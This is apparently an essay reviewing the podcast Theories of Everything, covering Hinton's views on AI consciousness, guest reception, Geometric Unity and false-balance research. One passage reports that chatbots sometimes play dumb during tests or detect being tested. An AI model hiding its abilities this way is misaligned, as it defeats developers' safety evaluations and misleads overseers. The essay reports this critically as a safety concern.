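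Hinton does connect subjective experience to public attitudes about AI risk. In the abstract of his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, he speculates about why the public is not more scared of an AI takeover. He proposes to address the idea that LLMs are "just stochastic parrots", which repeat likely phrases without understanding them, and the idea that AIs cannot have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires. He seems to think people feel safe because they believe they have something that machines can never have. But by June 2026, according to CEOInterviews, he had said that he rarely emphasizes his belief in conscious AI because it "puts people off from the other safety messages".

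The second judgement looks sounder. A listener who thinks that a machine without feelings can't be dangerous is mistaken, but the quickest correction is to explain that pursuing a goal doesn't require feelings. Hinton instead asks the listener to accept a disputed theory of experience first. Anyone who rejects the theory, as many philosophers would, may discount his warning too.

In Jaimungal's episode, the chapters on mind and experience run about 29 minutes, including a later five-minute chapter of predictions about subjective experience, and those on the threat, the pace of development, China, society and the future run about 28. A separate chapter of nearly 14 minutes, on understanding and intelligence, bears more on the risk than the discussion of experience does, because a system that understands its situation can plan better. Listeners interested in consciousness get far more here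 than from the Big Technology Podcast interview of June 2026, where the interviewer spent less than three minutes on the subject, going by the chapter times that CEOInterviews lists. But Jaimungal could have better helped listeners judge the danger by spending some of the 29 minutes on mind and experience on whether training can stop an agent from seeking control instead.

Whether AI systems are conscious matters for how people should respond to the danger. If they can suffer, then safety measures such as shutting them down, retraining them or keeping them under constant restraint could wrong them. This makes the problem harder, though it doesn't make a takeover more likely.

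### Nick Frosst's disagreement

Five months after the episode, in late June 2025, Hinton made the same case at Toronto Tech Week, where he gave a lecture at the University of Toronto's Convocation Hall and then debated Nick Frosst, his former protégé and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. The CBC journalist Nora Young moderated. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports that Hinton argued that LLMs are capable of subjective experience and that their consciousness is "quite close" to our own. Frosst disagreed, calling them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree".

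Frosst's quip refutes nothing, and taken literally it even grants language models a little consciousness, though less than trees. But the audience learned from it that someone who had worked with Hinton and now builds language models for a living thinks he is badly wrong. Jaimungal's interview included no critic with that standing. The episode notes link to Jaimungal's earlier interviews with Dennett, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Roger Penrose, and to Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind*, which argues that human understanding is more than computation. Listeners could find strong opposition there, but Hinton didn't have to answer it.

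According to Kalvapalle, Frosst also disputed Hinton's view of the extent and nature of the risks, though he agreed that AI safety is important. The audience had reason to be careful with both men. Frosst's company sells language models, so he has a commercial interest in a calmer view, and Hinton had just compared technology companies that resist regulation to oil companies. The order of the evening was useful because Hinton could set out his whole argument in the lecture without interruption, as he could with Jaimungal, and faced a critic only afterwards.

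### Hinton's position in 2026

Hinton has taken this view for years, with varying confidence. In a late 2023 talk, he suggested that chatbots may have subjective experience, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. In December 2025 he said that AIs "may already" be conscious, according to NetEase (2025). In June 2026 he said "I believe they're already conscious" in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, which describes him as still very much an outlier in his field.

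His evidence had also changed. Hinton said that chatbots sometimes play dumb during tests or ask whether they are being tested, and that researchers then describe the model as "aware" of the test. He argued that in ordinary speech, being aware means being conscious. This argument is weaker than the prism one, because people also say that a phone is aware of its location and mean only that it has and uses that information. Critics made much the same point to Big Technology, saying that a model can recognize a test without experiencing anything. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared believing that an LLM is conscious to mistaking a convincing deepfake for a real recording.

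The behaviour itself is a serious safety problem because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and a model that hides its abilities when it detects a test could pass while remaining dangerous. Even so, Hinton told the same interviewer that he was more optimistic than a year or two earlier about designing AI that cares about us. He often explains the idea with a mother and her baby, the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Evolution gave mothers the instinct to care for their babies, but nobody yet has a reliable way to train an equivalent into a machine or check that it is there.

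## How guests, scientists and listeners have received the show

Hinton talks to many interviewers, so his appearance on Theories of Everything is only weak evidence that scientists respect the show. Other evidence of the show's reception includes an award, an invitation from a public broadcaster, remarks by guests and some pointed criticism. Very little of it concerns how well Jaimungal questions his guests, since most is about the show's reputation or choice of guests.

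### Awards and audience size

In 2024 Jaimungal won a fellowship from O'Shaughnessy Ventures, a company that funds creative and scientific projects. The company's profile, *Curt Jaimungal*, gives his "Top Goal" as advancing research on AI, consciousness and theoretical physics by exploring "the boundaries and connections between them". This goal is so broad that it would be hard to fail at. The project also includes an interdisciplinary research platform and an educational hub. The company has written only "Coming Soon" under project updates. The fellowship shows that a funder liked his plans, but not whether anyone who knows the physics or the philosophy assessed the interviews.

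GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, invited Jaimungal to be guest moderator of one of its public forums. Its biography of him, *Curt Jaimungal*, gives the show's subscriber count as 500,000. The biography is undated but mentions the fellowship, so the figure is from 2024 or later. That is a large number for such technical material, though it doesn't show how many people finish a two-hour interview or follow the argument. The invitation is better evidence of skill, since GBH trusted him to run a discussion. However, moderating a forum is closer to hosting a theolocution than to questioning a single guest, and someone who moderates well can still be a gentle interviewer.

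GBH calls Jaimungal a "scientist" and O'Shaughnessy Ventures calls him a "mathematical physicist". Both descriptions inflate his credentials, since he claims only a degree in mathematical physics. Listeners who think he is a working physicist may assume he would catch a guest's mistake, and so take his silence for agreement.

### What guests think of it

Several guests have recommended the show to their own readers. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a severe critic of string theory, announced his episode in *Unification, Spinors, Twistors, String Theory* (2023) and called quite a few of the others "well worth watching". Tyler Cowen called the show "a very impressive YouTube site" on Marginal Revolution and noted that his own episode was available in 26 languages. Scott Aaronson told his blog's readers, in a post excerpted by ooh.directory, to look him up on the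 show if they "still haven't had enough of me". Florida Atlantic University lists two of its researchers' appearances in a news feed, one on the nature of language and one on Wolfram, Leibniz and consciousness.

These guests have reputations to protect and would probably not advertise a show that embarrassed them, but their approval is a biased sample. Researchers who turned Jaimungal down have no episode to announce, and those who accepted got two hours to explain their work to a large audience. Woit, for example, spent much of his episode on his own ideas about unifying physics, which he was developing outside the mainstream. Guests who enjoyed talking at length are not good judges of whether Jaimungal should have interrupted them.

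The Institute of Art and Ideas, which runs philosophy events, quotes Marwa ElDiwiny of the Soft Robotics Podcast in its speaker biography, *Curt Jaimungal*. She calls him "one of the most intellectually honest and sincere individuals", but speaker biographies don't usually include criticism. In a July 2021 review on Chartable, a listener called Colehead praised his "openness and humility" and his habit of building from simple ideas to complex ones without underestimating the audience. That fairly describes the Spekkens interview, which came years later, but it is one person's opinion.

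### Letting people talk

The most common complaint is about the same openness. On 4 December 2026 a mathematician who posts on Mastodon as theHigherGeometer (2026) was surprised to see Kevin Buzzard on the show, and called it "wild". The mathematician asked whether Jaimungal was moving away from "randos (or infamous characters)" with unrealistic theories and towards serious people, and described his style as "very much letting people talk". The mathematician had not listened to the Buzzard episode, was relying on memories of videos that YouTube had recommended, and acknowledged that those memories might be wrong.

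Buzzard is a mathematician at Imperial College London. According to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, he is training computers to prove Fermat's last theorem, which already has an accepted proof of about 130 pages. He wants to formalize the mathematics, writing it in enough detail for a computer to check every step. His name therefore looked out of place beside speculative theories of the universe. An interviewer can safely let Buzzard talk, because the computer will reject a faulty proof however persuasive its author is. A new theory of consciousness has no such check, so the host's questions may be the only test of it that listeners hear.

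The description of Jaimungal's style broadly fits his conversation with Brian Keating. The suggestion that the show has only recently attracted serious guests is mostly wrong. Roger Penrose and Noam Chomsky had appeared by the time GBH wrote its biography. Woit came on in 2023, and Jaimungal interviewed Gregory Chaitin, the founder of algorithmic information theory, in August 2024. In a 2025 episode, a year and a half before the Mastodon post, the mathematician Yang-Hui He discussed how AI was changing pure mathematics, a subject close to Buzzard's. Jacob Tsimerman came on days after winning the Fields Medal.

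Jaimungal's episode titles may explain the impression better than his choice of guests. He called Chaitin's episode "The Slow Death of Scientific Innovation" and the careful Spekkens interview "This Quantum Physicist Says The Wave Function Isn't Real". Someone who sees only the titles in a list of recommendations could easily mistake an established researcher for a crank.

### Geometric Unity

The harshest criticism concerns Eric Weinstein, a podcaster with a doctorate in mathematical physics, and his proposed theory of everything, Geometric Unity. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician with a doctorate from MIT, and a pseudonymous co-author wrote a paper describing flaws in the theory. In August 2025 Nguyen published a long post about how popular science communicators had treated the dispute. According to a summary by Emerson1 in *Exposing Credibility Issues Among Popular Science Communicators*,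 Nguyen accused Keating and Jaimungal of putting "tribe loyalty" ahead of the scientific process.

Readers of Woit's blog argued about whether Jaimungal was helping to promote Weinstein in the comments on Woit (2025), *Epistemic Collapse at the WSJ*, a post attacking a Wall Street Journal article on "conspiracy physics". A commenter called GS wrote that Weinstein refuses to address a paper's objections to his theory, Geometric Unity, because one of its authors uses a pseudonym, and that Jaimungal, Keating and Sabine Hossenfelder were helping to promote the theory on YouTube. Another commenter, Rollil, also thought that popularizers including Jaimungal were propping Weinstein up. Einekleine found this funny, replying that Hossenfelder had been very critical of Geometric Unity in the video in question and that Jaimungal was so new to podcasting that Weinstein was more likely to be propping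 him up. Woit thought the whole affair was "internet drama" with no bearing on the real problems of physics.

Einekleine's point about Jaimungal is a weak defence because it concerns who gained more publicity from the association, and a host can fail to challenge a theory whichever of them is better known. Woit's dismissal does not help a listener who wants to know whether Geometric Unity works. If the published objections are wrong, Weinstein could explain why, and using a pseudonym does not affect whether a calculation is correct. An interviewer who gives such a theory hours of attention should put the main objections to its author and press for an answer. Interviewing Weinstein is not in itself promotion, and nobody has grounds to say that he bought the attention, since guests do not pay to appear.

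A broader criticism of physics podcasts applies less to Jaimungal. In the Decoding the Gurus episode *The Rise of the Science Populists with Sam Gregson and Tim Henke* (2026), two physicists discuss communicators who present themselves as lone truth-tellers fighting a corrupt academic elite. The episode notes list Hossenfelder, Weinstein, Keating and the astronomer Avi Loeb as examples. They link to Theories of Everything, but a link alone doesn't imply criticism, since they also link to Woit's blog and to the podcast of Sean Carroll, a prominent defender of mainstream physics. Jaimungal seeks out academics and doesn't usually present himself as their victim. The risk with his show is that a guest with a grievance against academia can use its technical reputation to look more credible.

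### Jaimungal's case for openness

Jaimungal's description of the podcast offers an answer to these critics. He writes that he is "more and more opening up to alternative approaches" and embracing unconventional ideas in order "to conduct research during this podcast, rather than merely conveying existing information". On this view, a show limited to established theories could not help find a new one. An older description, which P2P Foundation's *Theories of Everything* reproduces, described something more like a survey of the "pros, cons, and relations" of string theory, Geometric Unity, Stephen Wolfram's physics model and theories based on consciousness.

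The older promise is easier to defend. Listing Geometric Unity beside string theory is reasonable if the audience also hears the cons. Research needs even more criticism than a survey does, because most new ideas in fundamental physics turn out to be wrong. Jaimungal came closest to providing that much criticism when he paired Barandes with Aaronson.

Jaimungal also describes the show differently in different places. He omits the remark about alternative approaches from the channel description that names academics as the show's audience. Both descriptions may be true, but a viewer who read only the one naming academics would have less warning that some guests' theories have little support among experts.

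### False balance

Including a critic can also create false balance, the term journalists use when a report gives two sides equal room although nearly all the experts are on one side. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds 'bothsidesism' in journalism undermines science* (2022) discusses the usual example, climate change, alongside coverage of COVID-19. A theolocution presents two guests as equals, so listeners might conclude that experts are about evenly split between their views.

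In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested this effect under conditions that should have made it easy to resist. He gave every participant a table showing how many experts on a panel were positive, neutral or negative. The experts were film critics judging a film in some experiments and economists judging a policy statement in others. A control group saw only the table. The "balance" group also read one real comment from each side, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments. Participants then rated how much the experts agreed, without giving their own opinions.

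For the first study, he took films released in 2013 from the review site Metacritic. The "good" films had average scores between 82 and 96 out of 100, which meant the critics largely agreed, and the "mediocre" ones scored just under 50. Sixty people rated excerpts from reviews of 16 films, and he used their ratings to choose five films of each kind. He removed titles and actors' names so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

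The balance group distinguished less clearly between issues on which experts agreed and issues on which they didn't, even though the comments added no information about the overall split beyond what was in the table. They also saw less agreement in general, and were less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy even when the consensus was strong. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, people who read the comments were about one-third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

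Koehler suggests several possible causes but did not test which was responsible. People may make too little allowance for how an example was chosen. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and judged prison guards in general more harshly, even when they knew the interviewers had picked him for his cruelty. Podcast guests are also unusual, since a host looks for people with striking views. Another possible cause is that two opposed comments lead people to divide opinion into two camps and assume the split is closer to even.

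Earlier research was less consistent. Koehler reports that newspaper articles giving arguments for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers think experts were less certain. But in a 2004 study of news about climate change, adding a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect. In a 2012 study, opposing articles raised readers' uncertainty on one issue and lowered it on another.

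None of these experiments tested Theories of Everything. Koehler's participants read a sentence or two from each side, while Jaimungal's listeners hear two people explain themselves for two hours. The extra time could help, because questioning may expose a weak position. It could also make things worse if a fluent speaker with few supporters seems as authoritative as one who represents nearly everyone in the field.

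Hosts can reduce the problem by telling the audience where most experts stand. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which a statement of the expert consensus led readers to give less weight to climate change deniers. Koehler's participants were still misled by the comments even though they had the full count, so this information may reduce the distortion without removing it. Jaimungal could add such a statement to an introduction in a few seconds.

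### Whether experts disagree about AI consciousness

The false-balance objection is much weaker for AI consciousness than for climate change, because the experts really do disagree. Hinton and Peter Godfrey-Smith, for instance, have taken opposite sides on Jaimungal's show. Specialists also disagree about the theories for settling the question. Scientific American's *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him* recounts how Aaronson raised the objection about simple devices against integrated information theory, using a compact disc as his example. Tononi, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Max Tegmark all disputed his critique, and Aaronson answered them. A theolocution between Aaronson and Tononi would give listeners an accurate picture of an ongoing dispute.

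But even when experts really disagree, they may not be evenly divided. Hinton's claim that today's chatbots are conscious is a minority view, and an episode that paired him with one sceptic could make it look as if half of experts shared it. Jaimungal's pairing of Bach and Goertzel had nearly the opposite fault. Both men think machines could be conscious, so a newcomer might have concluded that experts had settled that question and disagreed only about cases such as electrons and hats.
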